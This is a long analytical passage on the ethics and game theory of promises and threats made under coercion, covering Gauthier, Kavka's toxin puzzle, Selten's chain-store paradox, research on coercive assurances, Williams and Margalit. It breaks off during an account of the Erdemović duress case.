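David Gauthier offered an argument for keeping agreements in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He contrasted two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever will best serve her own ends from then on. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to keep them, even when breaking one would benefit her more. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, the constrained disposition is rational to acquire because it gives people the highest utility they can practically attain in dealing with others who share it, and once they have it, it is rational to act on it.

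Constrained maximizers do not cooperate with everyone, so a good deal depends on how well they can recognise one another. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Suppose that two people meet once, and each either cooperates or defects. The model needs these quantities:

- 1 is the payoff to someone who defects while the other cooperates, and 0 is the payoff to the person she exploits.
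- *u*″ is the payoff to each if both cooperate, and *u*′ is the lower payoff to each if both defect. Both lie between 0 and 1.
- *r* is the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, and so the chance of meeting one.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one will take her for a cooperator while the other sees through her, so that she cooperates and the other exploits her.

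Everyone can count on *u*′ as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ when she meets another and they recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses *u*′ when a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. She therefore expects

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ whenever she meets and exploits a constrained one, so she expects

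*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

The constrained maximizer does better if her total is larger. Subtracting *u*′ from both sides, moving her losses to the right and dividing by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

The first fraction after the inequality sign compares a cheat's gain from exploiting someone to honest people's gain from cooperating. The last fraction reflects the danger of being exploited, which grows as honest people become rarer.

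If *u*″ is 2/3, *u*′ is 1/3 and *r* is 1/2, the two fractions come to 2 and 1, so the threshold is 3, meaning that honest people must recognise one another more than three times as often as cheats exploit them. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained maximizer has an expected utility of about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained maximizer expects 0.40 and the straightforward one 0.47, so cheating is the better strategy. If only one person in ten is honest, the threshold rises to 11.

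Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but objects that the model does not show what Gauthier wanted it to. The argument works for one person entering a population of people who follow rules rather than choose rationally. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, *r* depends on their choices, so a newcomer can't treat it as fixed.

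The bandit's agreement with the traveller is mutually beneficial only compared with the traveller's death. Gauthier did not allow bargainers to count advantages they had gained by making others worse off, and without the bandit the traveller would have been in no danger. A constrained maximizer could therefore pay the driver in the desert and refuse to pay the bandit, much as Locke would recommend. But a perceptive bandit will foresee this and keep her prisoner. Someone known to keep only fair agreements is safer from people who plan ahead and choose their victims, but in greater danger once one of them has caught her.

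### Pledges and threats

Gauthier later changed his mind about when a useful commitment justifies the act that fulfils it. He had held that an act is rational if forming the intention to do it was best at the time, and he applied this to threats as well as promises. On that view, if a country's leader could best prevent a nuclear attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, it would be rational for her to retaliate if an attack came anyway, even though retaliating would then only add to the deaths.

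In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up this defence of deterrence. He argued instead that, when the time comes to act, a person should carry out a commitment only if she expects doing so to leave her better off than if she had never made it.

Gauthier explained the difference with two stories about farmers. In the first, a farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he doesn't particularly like his neighbour. The neighbour will help him only if he sincerely commits to helping in return, which Gauthier called giving an assurance. After his own harvest, the farmer would be better off leaving for Florida at once. But even if he helps his neighbour, he is better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone,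 so he should help.

In the other story, the farmer and a neighbour share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbour plans to stop contributing, because he knows the farmer needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The farmer threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer will have no usable lane and will be worse off than if he had never made the threat. So he should not carry it out, and since he can see this beforehand, he can't sincerely make it.

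By the time a person has to keep a pledge, it has already worked, whereas they have to carry out a threat only if it has failed. The comparison of theories below uses "the standard theory" for the view that people should do whatever will have the best results from now on.

| Should a rational person go through with it? | Standard theory | Gauthier's earlier theory | Gauthier in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
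| A pledge that brought the benefit she hoped for | No | Yes | Yes |
| A pledge that was a good bet but turned out badly | No | Yes | Only as part of a policy that still benefits her |
| A threat that failed | No | Yes | Only as part of a policy that still benefits her |
| A threat whose execution would destroy her | No | Yes | No |

The entries about policies come from a problem Gauthier noticed in his own test. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that mutual help will be worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Pledging has an expected value of 6.4, so it looks sensible. But if the farmer is unlucky, helping his neighbour will leave him with nothing instead of 5, so under the test he need not keep his pledge. In Gauthier's example, the neighbour expects 8 from helping a farmer who might drop out and 9 from refusing,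 so he refuses. To get his help, the farmer must be willing to keep his pledge even if it turns out badly. Gauthier therefore applied the test to a general policy of making and keeping pledges. A person can lose by keeping one pledge and still be better off than if she had never adopted the policy.

By this test the traveller should pay the ransom, because he ends up with 90 and would be dead if he had made no promise. But suppose he learns on the way home that soldiers were about to storm the camp and would certainly have rescued him. He would have had 100 without the promise, so he no longer has this reason to pay unless he has a wider policy of keeping such promises.

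Gauthier deliberately left morality out of the essay, so who put the traveller in danger makes no difference to his test. The test compares paying the ransom with being a captive who made no promise, while in *Morals by Agreement* he would have compared it with never having met the bandit. The essay's test therefore supports paying a ransom that the earlier book gave the traveller no reason to pay.

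Gauthier's view also limits what a coercer can get someone to promise sincerely. Suppose a weak state values its continued existence at 100, and each year's tribute costs it 4. Ten years of tribute would cost 40, so the state would still be better off than if it had refused and been destroyed. Thirty years would cost 120. If the weak state reasons as Gauthier recommends, it can't sincerely promise that much, however frightened it is. A strong state that understands this may do better to ask for ten years.

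### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention, and if she passes, the money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink. She may then change her mind and keep the money. The case involves no captor, and she would let nobody down by not drinking.

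She would happily be ill for a day to become a millionaire. But she knows that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking then will only make her ill. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she does not now intend to drink. She can't get round this by hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink, or by having a hypnotist implant the intention, because the contract forbids such tricks.

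Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because it would be useful to have. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence, and the woman has no reason to drink the toxin. The million dollars offered for intending to drink it gives her a reason to form the intention, but not to drink.

Gauthier thought that she should form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. He imagined her spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube that would release the toxin into her mouth in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire, it would be worth the discomfort. He concluded that deciding to drink and then doing so must be at least as sensible, since it would earn the same million without the unpleasant night. This shows that the ability to bind herself would be valuable. But a woman strapped to a couch has no decision to make in the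 morning, whereas the person in the puzzle must still decide whether to drink.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice supports Gauthier's answer. McClennen distinguished a sophisticated chooser, who predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she would abandon, from a resolute chooser, who adopts the best plan and sticks to it if nothing unexpected happens. The sophisticated chooser foresees that she won't drink, so she never gets the million, while the resolute chooser gets it and is ill for a day. The resolute chooser does better by both choosers' standards, and McClennen took this as a reason to count her as rational.

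Alfred Mele criticised the connection that Gauthier and McClennen both draw between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, raises what he calls the reversion problem, which affects both of Gauthier's theories. If it is rational to adopt a disposition because of what it leads others to do, the same reasoning seems to favour dropping it once they have acted. At midnight the woman benefits from being someone who drinks, but a minute later, with the scan complete, she would benefit from becoming someone who doesn't. McClennen could reply that a resolute person does not reopen the question, but the dispute is about whether she should.

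MacIntosh's own solution is for the person under threat to change what she wants. If forming an intention would serve her present aims, it is rational for her to adopt a new aim that acting on the intention would serve. A person who needs others to trust her should come to care more about keeping promises than about whatever she wanted before. Keeping the agreement then serves her aims in the ordinary way. Many philosophers would call this bad faith, though MacIntosh argues that their view leads to contradictions. Few people can acquire a new aim at short notice, although bringing up a child to value honesty does something similar more slowly.

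Critics of Gauthier seem to be right about the woman with the toxin. If she cares only about money and comfort, she has no reason to drink once the money is hers. But the puzzle is less relevant to agreements than it may appear. Kavka's contract rules out promising to drink, because a promise to someone who wouldn't release her would give her a separate reason to do it. A captive or a weak state that makes a promise may have that reason from the start. The toxin puzzle shows that the usefulness of having made the promise does not add another reason to keep it.

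### When the pressure goes away

Suppose a radio manufacturer thinks a government's safety tests are pointless, but promises to test every model it sells for ten years because it would otherwise lose its licence and close. Four years later a new minister sacks the inspectors, and nobody would notice if the manufacturer stopped testing.

If the firm had complied without promising anything, it could stop without breaking its word. It would need to check that the law no longer required the tests and that they were pointless, as it believed. A firm that had accepted the rule would need a reason to drop it other than the absence of inspectors. Since this firm made a promise, it also has to consider the government and the customers who relied on that promise.

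The firm might say that it promised under duress. Locke's argument would help it only if the government had no right to demand the tests, just as an official has no right to demand a bribe. If the government was entitled to refuse a licence, the firm is more like the drunk driver who promised the judge he would stay sober. It agreed to ten years of testing in return for ten years in the market, and it has already had four years in the market. By Gauthier's later test, it should keep testing provided it is still better off than it would have been without a licence.

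The firm could have a better excuse if circumstances had changed. If a new study shows that the test damages radios and causes fires, the firm has learned something neither side knew when it promised. If it is merely tired of paying for the tests, Hobbes's reply applies, because it knew about the cost and promised anyway. The same distinction helps in judging any organisation that revises a commitment it made under pressure, as AI companies have done with some of their safety commitments.

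The firm could have avoided some of this difficulty by promising less, for example by offering to test its radios only while the government also inspected its competitors. A conditional promise is easier to keep, but it may not be enough to get the licence, just as the farmer's neighbour would not help in return for a pledge that depended on luck. A firm that promises unconditionally because a conditional promise would not have secured the licence can't later act as though its promise had included the condition.

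The firm can still ask to be released from the agreement. Hobbes thought people are freed from a covenant either by performing it or by being forgiven it. If the new minister agrees that the tests are useless, she can release the firm openly, and others will have no reason to trust it less. If the firm would rather stop testing quietly than ask her, it probably expects her to refuse.

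## When giving in invites further demands

A gang orders a restaurant owner to pay $10,000 and threatens to burn the place down if she refuses. The restaurant is worth $60,000 to her, and she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the gang would do it. Paying costs her $10,000, while refusing has an expected cost of $42,000 (0.7 × $60,000). If nobody will ever threaten her again, she should pay. But the gang may come back next month, knowing that she paid the first time.

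Suppose each payment leads to another demand for the same amount with probability *s*. The first payment costs 10, the possible second one adds 10*s*, the third adds 10*s*², and the whole series comes to 10/(1 − *s*). Suppose too that refusing once ends the demands, because the gang will either burn the restaurant or look for an easier target. She should then pay only if

10/(1 − *s*) < 42

which means only if *s* is below about 0.76. If the gang is as likely as not to return each time, paying costs 20 and is still the better choice. If the chance is nine in ten, paying costs 100, and even the certain loss of the restaurant would be cheaper.

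Paying once and refusing next time would cost her 10 + 42*s*, which is less than 42 only if *s* is below the same limit of 0.76. If paying is worthwhile today, it will be worthwhile next month too, because she will face the same choice. This plan makes sense only if she can use the time to make refusal cheaper, for example by installing sprinklers or moving her best equipment elsewhere.

The limit on *s* is lower if the demands grow. If each is 20 per cent larger than the last, she should pay only if *s* is below about 0.63.

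### Being worth threatening

The owner can influence *s*, because whether the gang comes back depends partly on what it thinks she will do. Schelling argued that being rational, easy to reach and in control of one's own money can be a disadvantage when one is threatened. A gang gains nothing by threatening someone who can't pay, so it has more reason to threaten people it knows can yield. Schelling suggested that a person might escape extortion by drugging himself, as the father in Parfit's story does, by getting a court to freeze his assets, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with.

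An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. The law must have seemed cruel to villagers with pirates on the beach, but pirates who knew that villagers obeyed it had less reason to land. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way. A landlord can still threaten tenants who vote against him, but because they can't prove how they voted, he can't make the punishment depend on their votes.

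Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, analyzes a game in which two countries each decide whether to escalate a crisis. If both escalate, each loses 5. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither does, nothing changes. In the outcome Slantchev thinks most plausible, each escalates with probability one in five and loses 0.2 on average. But if one country first visibly gives up the option of backing down, it gains 1, because the other will give way and lose 1 rather than escalate and lose 5.

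Coercers can get around this with what Slantchev calls salami tactics, a series of steps that are each too small to provoke the response they fear. In his imagined example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the local army, then a division to calm the border, until it has cut off West Berlin. A restaurant owner who would certainly refuse to pay $10,000 might still give the gang free meals, then a weekly envelope of cash. To refuse effectively, she needs a line that the gang can't cross without both sides noticing.

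### The chain-store paradox

If many people might threaten the owner, she seems to have a further reason to refuse, since each can learn from how she treated the others. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a game in which this reasoning conflicts with backward induction. A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the store earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 in some other business. If the rival enters, the store can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with nothing.

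Sharing all twenty markets would earn the store 40. If it fought the first three rivals and frightened off the other seventeen, it would earn 85. Even if it had to fight eleven before the rest gave up, it would earn 45.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* sets out the argument against fighting. In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to frighten, so the store will share the market whatever it did before. Since everyone knows this, a price war in the nineteenth town can't deter the last rival, and the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so a perfectly rational store shares every market. Selten thought well-informed people would not play like this, and explained the difference by the limits of human rationality.

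In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) kept the players rational but made the rivals slightly unsure of the store's payoffs. The rivals suspect the store may be tough, meaning it would rather fight than share. An ordinary store can then gain by behaving like a tough one.

Let *t* be the probability a rival assigns to the store being tough. With Selten's payoffs, a rival earns 1 by staying out. If it enters, it earns 0 if the store starts a price war and 2 otherwise, so it stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In the last town only a tough store would fight, so the last rival stays out if *t* is above 1/2.

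In the nineteenth town, an ordinary store might also fight, to make the last rival think it is tough. If *t* is below 1/2, it can't do this every time, because the last rival would then learn nothing from seeing a fight. In equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone, the store fights just often enough that a rival who sees a fight raises *t* to 1/2. The total chance of a fight is then 2*t*, so the nineteenth rival stays out if *t* is above 1/4. This threshold halves with each earlier town. If rivals initially think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store is tough, the first eleven will stay out.

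Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a related model in the same year. Trockel (1986) discusses this work and acknowledges that the problem is abstract and that Selten's model disregards many aspects of real markets. Still, the models support the sensible advice to refuse early in a long series of demands and be readier to yield near the end. A restaurant owner who will retire next month has little use for a reputation. She also gains none by refusing if only a gang about to leave town hears about it.

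### Punishment after compliance

So far the owner has assumed that the gang will leave her restaurant standing if she pays. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it will burn the place down anyway after her last payment, perhaps to frighten the other restaurants in the street. This adds 0.3 × 60, or 18, to the cost of paying, so she should pay only if

10/(1 − *s*) + 18 < 42

and the limit on *s* falls from about 0.76 to about 0.58. If the chance of arson after payment were above about 0.53, she should refuse even a demand that she knew would be the last.

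Let *p* be the chance of a fire if she refuses to pay and *c* the chance if she pays. Paying reduces that chance by *p* − *c*, which here is 0.4. If the gang recruits more men, *p* might rise to 0.9. But if *c* also rises to 0.6, because nobody is left who could restrain the gang, the difference shrinks to 0.3 and she should pay only if *s* is below about 0.44. She would then have less reason to pay than when the gang was weaker.

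An assurance is a coercer's implied promise not to punish the target, or demand more, once the target complies. Schelling observed that someone who threatens to shoot if his target takes another step must also convince her that he won't shoot if she stops. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so, because a strong state can easily make further demands. They think a strong state can make up for this by gaining a reputation for restraint.

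They tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened to put pressure on American forces nearby if it refused. The researchers randomly varied whether experts said that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. Respondents also read that China had agreed five years earlier to divide another group of islands with Vietnam. The researchers varied whether China had then kept to the deal or pressed Vietnam for more.

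Respondents took the role of a policy adviser. They rated on five-point scales how likely China was to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused the demand, and if it complied. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The table gives the average changes in points.

| What respondents read | Belief in China's threat | Belief in China's assurance | Resolve to refuse |
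|---|---|---|---|
| China, not the United States, was stronger in the region | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China had kept its deal with Vietnam | No clear change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

China's restraint towards Vietnam made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist, without making its threat any less believable. Power also helped China overall, because it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could instead hurt a country whose threat is already highly credible, since it would add little to the threat while still weakening the assurance. The experiment could not show this because its respondents were unsure about the threat to begin with.

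The effects were modest, and people reading about a crisis risk nothing by being defiant. But the respondents learned of only one earlier deal, while real governments often have decades of behaviour to judge from.

Cebul and colleagues also disagree with the political scientist Todd Sechser about why weak states resist. Sechser argues that these states want a reputation for toughness, which could deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that a weak state expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it holds on to what it has for as long as it can. Refusing could protect the restaurant owner from later demands if the gang would return only because she had paid. But if the gang means to take everything regardless, her reputation makes no difference, and she might do better to sell the restaurant.

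### Why targets defy threats they believe

Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, calls this problem the assurance dilemma. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his later book, cites estimates that American threats have succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, a poor record for such a powerful country. Pauly argues that targets often believe the threat but doubt that complying will spare them, and he gives three reasons why.

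A coercer may use one punishment to back several demands. In the 1970s and 1980s, other countries pressed South Africa both to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and to end apartheid. Its leaders saw no point in signing because they expected the economic sanctions to continue over apartheid anyway. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, by contrast, the Obama administration separated the sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme from those over its missiles and foreign policy.

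A coercer may also be unable to stop others from punishing the target. The restaurant owner gains little by paying one gang if a rival gang will burn the restaurant down anyway. Iran faced a similar risk from Israel, which was not a party to the negotiations and might have bombed the nuclear sites on its own.

Finally, a target may fear that complying will reveal something that makes the coercer angrier or greedier. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew about them. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". When the United States and Britain negotiated with Libya in 2003, they shared intelligence about its secret nuclear purchases to show Muammar Gaddafi that a confession would tell them little new. He gave up the programme. Eight years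 later American and British air power helped overthrow him, so an assurance that persuades a target may still prove worthless.

Pauly reconstructs what these leaders believed from archives, recordings and interviews, which are better evidence than their actions alone. But his case studies cover only four countries, and one episode fits the theory less well. In 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, Iran scaled back its work on nuclear weapons although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran conceded only in part and moved some of the work underground. Another answer comes from the restaurant owner's calculation, in which the benefit of complying is *p* − *c* multiplied by the harm the coercer threatens. If the harm is terrible enough, complying may be worthwhile even when the assurance is weak, unless *p* and *c* are equal, in which case complying has no benefit however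 severe the threat.

The conclusion to the same book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, applies the argument to the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Hackers locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded between $300 and $600 to unlock each one, but after a week only about three hundred victims had paid. Many doubted that paying would restore their files, and they were right, because the hackers made little effort to restore them. Some victims presumably had backups and would have refused anyway.

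Pauly also discusses Japan in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil. Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions in late August, and President Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. When talks resumed in November, the ambassador was again ready to comply, but the Americans made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose a war they knew they would probably lose. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains a decision by such a militaristic government. Still, each concession had brought a larger demand, so the leaders had reason to think that *s* was high.

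### A policy of refusing threats

The owner's willingness to refuse would help her most if the gang foresaw it and never made the threat. Some decision theorists, including supporters of the functional decision theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, conclude that a person whose choices others can predict should refuse any threat made only to extract a concession. Under that theory, she should choose as though she were also deciding what the gang will predict.

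Suppose the gang approaches only owners it expects to pay, and predicts correctly with probability *a* whether an owner would pay or refuse. An owner who would pay receives a demand with probability *a*, so her expected loss is 10*a*. An owner who would refuse receives one only if the gang misjudges her, so her expected loss is 42(1 − *a*). Refusing is the better policy if *a* is above 42/52, or about 0.81, even if the gang never asks anyone twice. An owner who has already received a demand would lose less by paying, but above that threshold owners who would pay lose more on average than owners who would refuse.

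The same reasoning favours paying when a bandit has already captured a traveller, because the bandit frees only those he expects to pay. It favours refusing if the bandit also chooses whom to capture by predicting who will pay.

A policy of refusing works badly against coercers who don't predict how their victims will respond. Suppose some gangs threaten every restaurant, while the rest predict perfectly and leave alone the owners who would refuse. An owner who pays always loses 10, and an owner who refuses loses 42 whenever she meets a gang that threatens everyone. Refusing is therefore the worse policy if more than about 24 per cent of gangs threaten everyone. The WannaCry hackers, for example, could hardly have predicted how each of 230,000 computer owners would respond. A gang that knows some owners have adopted the policy could also deliberately avoid finding out which ones.

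Other coercers foresee a refusal and carry out the threat anyway. The Athenians had a reason to destroy Melos even if they expected it to resist, because their other subjects were watching. By Gauthier's later test, a coercer should not normally carry out a threat that has failed, but the owner can't rely on gangs to agree, since they may have a policy of always carrying out their threats. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, each able to make a binding final offer. If their letters cross, both are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Similarly, if an owner always refuses and a gang always carries out its threats, the gang will burn down the restaurant and get no money.

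The objection to drinking the toxin also applies to this policy, because refusing can't change what the gang predicted once the demand has arrived. Supporters of the policy reply that if the owner would give in at this point, the gang would probably have predicted that. But she needs the theory only if the demand will never recur and nobody else will learn how she responded. Otherwise she can refuse for the ordinary reason that her response will affect what people demand of her later.

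### How a public rule differs from extortion

The owner can follow a policy of refusing threats only if she can recognise them. *When Do Threats Work?* points out that when people say "you must pay your taxes", they mostly mean that you will be punished if you don't. If she refused every demand that came with a penalty, she would refuse to pay her taxes and soon be in court.

She could ask whether the other side would still impose the penalty if it had expected from the start that she would refuse. A tax office would, since it fines evaders whom it never expected to pay. A gang that only wants money from her would not, since burning down her restaurant would bring in none. But a gang that controls the whole street might burn down any restaurant that refuses, to keep the others paying, and this test would not distinguish it from a tax office.

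It is more useful to look at how the demand works. Suppose the city requires restaurants to install a fire-safety system by January or close. The system costs $10,000, exactly what the gang wants, but the owner has less reason to fear that complying will lead to further demands:

- The city has announced the rule. She can read what it requires, and can tell if an inspector asks for something else.
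- The rule is general. Every restaurant has to comply, so she doesn't mark herself out as someone who gives in, and the city can't ask more of her without asking more of restaurants that have better lawyers.
- The rule is limited. Once the system is in place, she has done what the city asked.
- She can appeal. If an inspector closes her restaurant anyway, a court can order the city to let it reopen.

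These features lower both *s* and *c*. Neither falls to zero, since the city might still tighten the rule next year, but it would do that because of a new fire or a new mayor, not because it had learned that this owner complies.

Officials can also use a public rule to extort. If an inspector ignores blocked fire exits all over town but closes the one restaurant that refused to cater his daughter's wedding, the rule is general in its wording but not in its enforcement. Someone who receives a demand addressed to them alone, as the AI company Anthropic did when the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum, should look especially hard for limits and a means of appeal. A rule can also have all these features and still be wrong. A law that bans every newspaper from criticising the government could be public, general, precise and open to appeal in court. An editor who obeyed it might face no further demands,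 but she would still have to decide whether she could accept this one.

The city has its own reason not to yield, since if it exempts a restaurant whose owner threatens to close, other owners will make the same threat. Schelling noted that negotiators everywhere resist requests by saying that a favour for one person would mean a favour for everyone. An owner who refuses to install the system in the hope that the city will back down should therefore expect the city to be more stubborn than the gang, which can try another restaurant instead.

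## Rules that require a wrong, and compliance under protest

If a rule requires someone to harm another person, the formula for comparing compliance with refusal can count that harm only as part of *k*, the cost of complying, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it. Many people think that some acts shouldn't be weighed this way at all, however much a person stands to lose by refusing.

Kant gives the classic example in *The Critique of Practical Reason*. A prince wants to destroy an honourable man and orders a subject to give false evidence against him. If the subject refuses, he will hang at once. Kant thinks the subject might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would have to admit that he could.

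Kant contrasts the prince's subject with a man who claims that his lust is irresistible. If a gallows stood outside the house, ready to hang him as soon as he had satisfied his lust, the man would find that he could resist, because he loves his life more. The prince's subject may have no desire stronger than his love of life, but he knows that the lie is wrong, and Kant infers that he can refuse to tell it because he knows he ought to.

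Kant's example shows that "I had no choice" is rarely literally true. It doesn't show that refusing to lie serves the subject's ends, since he may want to live more than anything else. That wouldn't have troubled Kant, because he thought moral requirements are binding and prudential ones are only advice. The example also can't persuade anyone who doubts that the lie would be wrong, because Kant assumes the subject already knows it is.

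If Kant is right, the subject should first rule out lying and then use the formula to compare the remaining options, such as fleeing, stalling or telling the truth. But it is hard to say which acts to rule out. The false witness knows that his lie will help to destroy a man, while a clerk who copies the prince's letters may have a one in ten thousand chance of helping to destroy one. If any chance of serious harm were enough to forbid an act, the drug company could neither sell its medicine nor withdraw it. An absolute prohibition must therefore specify how likely the harm has to be and how directly the person has to cause it, and setting those thresholds will probably require some weighing.

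### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Bernard Williams (1973) invented two cases to show what people miss when they weigh only results. In one, George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm, which is the familiar argument that someone worse will take one's place.

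In the other case, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers him, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much well-being they produce, will tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot. Williams thought they reach these answers too easily, because they hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On his view, each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill the villagers in pursuit of aims that are not Jim's. If the captain then told Jim "you leave me with no alternative," as coercers often tell people who resist them, he would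 be lying.

Williams connected this special responsibility with integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments on which a person has built his life. Under utilitarianism, George should treat his opposition to these weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it when other people's plans change total satisfaction. Williams thought it absurd to ask this of him. His objection did not rest on George's bad feelings, because one man's feelings count for little in the total, and a utilitarian would call them irrational if taking the job was right.

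The usual reply is that by refusing, George and Jim would put their own innocence ahead of other people's welfare. If the enthusiastic chemist would finish a weapon in five years and George would take eight, George's refusal brings the weapon three years closer and leaves his family poor. If Jim refuses, nineteen more people die. Williams admitted that this accusation of squeamishness is powerful, but he denied that it adds a new argument. Someone who calls Jim squeamish is asking him to see his horror as an unpleasant feeling, but for Jim it expresses the thought that shooting the villager would be wrong, and the accusation does not show that this thought is mistaken.

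Williams is right about that, but the people who would die if Jim refused can still ask him to justify refusing. Integrity alone is a poor defence, because a fanatic can also build his life around a commitment. Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He suggested asking how much of our objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. The villager Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the others live because Jim shoots him. George's case for complying is weaker because it depends on a prediction about a stranger, and on George working slowly for years without his employer replacing him.

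### Rotten compromises

Governments also agree to wrongs in order to survive or keep the peace, and the people harmed usually have no say. The philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks leaders may give up a good deal of justice for peace, and that even a shabby compromise can be worth making. But he thinks they should not make a rotten one, which *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2006) defines as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating people as though they were not human. He singles out this combination because he thinks morality rests on our shared humanity, so such a regime attacks morality itself.

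Margalit's main test case is the bargain over slavery in the United States Constitution of 1787, which let the importation of slaves continue until 1808 and required states to return people who had escaped. The framers did not create slavery, and Margalit thinks that the union probably weakened it in the end. But he judges them by what they could honestly have expected at the time, which had to include an end to slavery within a generation. His reason is that people may choose to sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody may impose that sacrifice on them.

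James Madison warned that twenty years would "produce all the mischief" that anyone could fear from the liberty to import slaves. He later defended the clause, arguing that the previous arrangement had set no limit. In 2006 Margalit thought that the clause pushed his test to its limit. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, Margalit (2009) was harsher, calling the recognition of slavery a cockroach in the soup rather than a fly in the ointment, meaning that it ruined the whole.

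His own test supports the harsher verdict. From 1808 Congress could ban the import of slaves, but a ban freed nobody already enslaved. Abolition did not come until 1865, so an enslaved person who was twenty in 1787 had little prospect of living to see it.

The framers have one defence left. Margalit admits that "come what may" is an overstatement, and that leaders may accept a rotten compromise if and only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. A defender could argue that without the union, the southern states would have kept slavery for longer and gone on importing slaves. This is a guess about history, much like those utilitarians have to make. But Margalit won't let the framers count a stronger army or a larger market in the bargain's favour, and the union's survival could justify it only as a way of reducing cruelty.

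Margalit's distinction helps less when someone is acting under a threat. When an audience member asked him about dealing with inhuman regimes that have nuclear weapons, he replied that coerced deals are different and that he had no recipe for them. The framers of the U.S. Constitution can't easily claim they were coerced. Some southern delegates threatened to stay out of the union, but this would have denied the other states a benefit they did not yet have. Compared with what those states already had, the delegates were making an offer on bad terms.

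### What duress excuses

Courts have judged people who did terrible things at gunpoint. On 16 July 1995, after the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, Dražen Erdemović and seven other members of his unit received orders to go to a farm near the town of Pilica. According to ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), an appeal judgement from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, buses brought about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys there, and a firing squad shot them in groups of ten over five hours. Erdemović, who was 23, said that he refused at first and was told to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the victims. He believed that he killed about seventy people.

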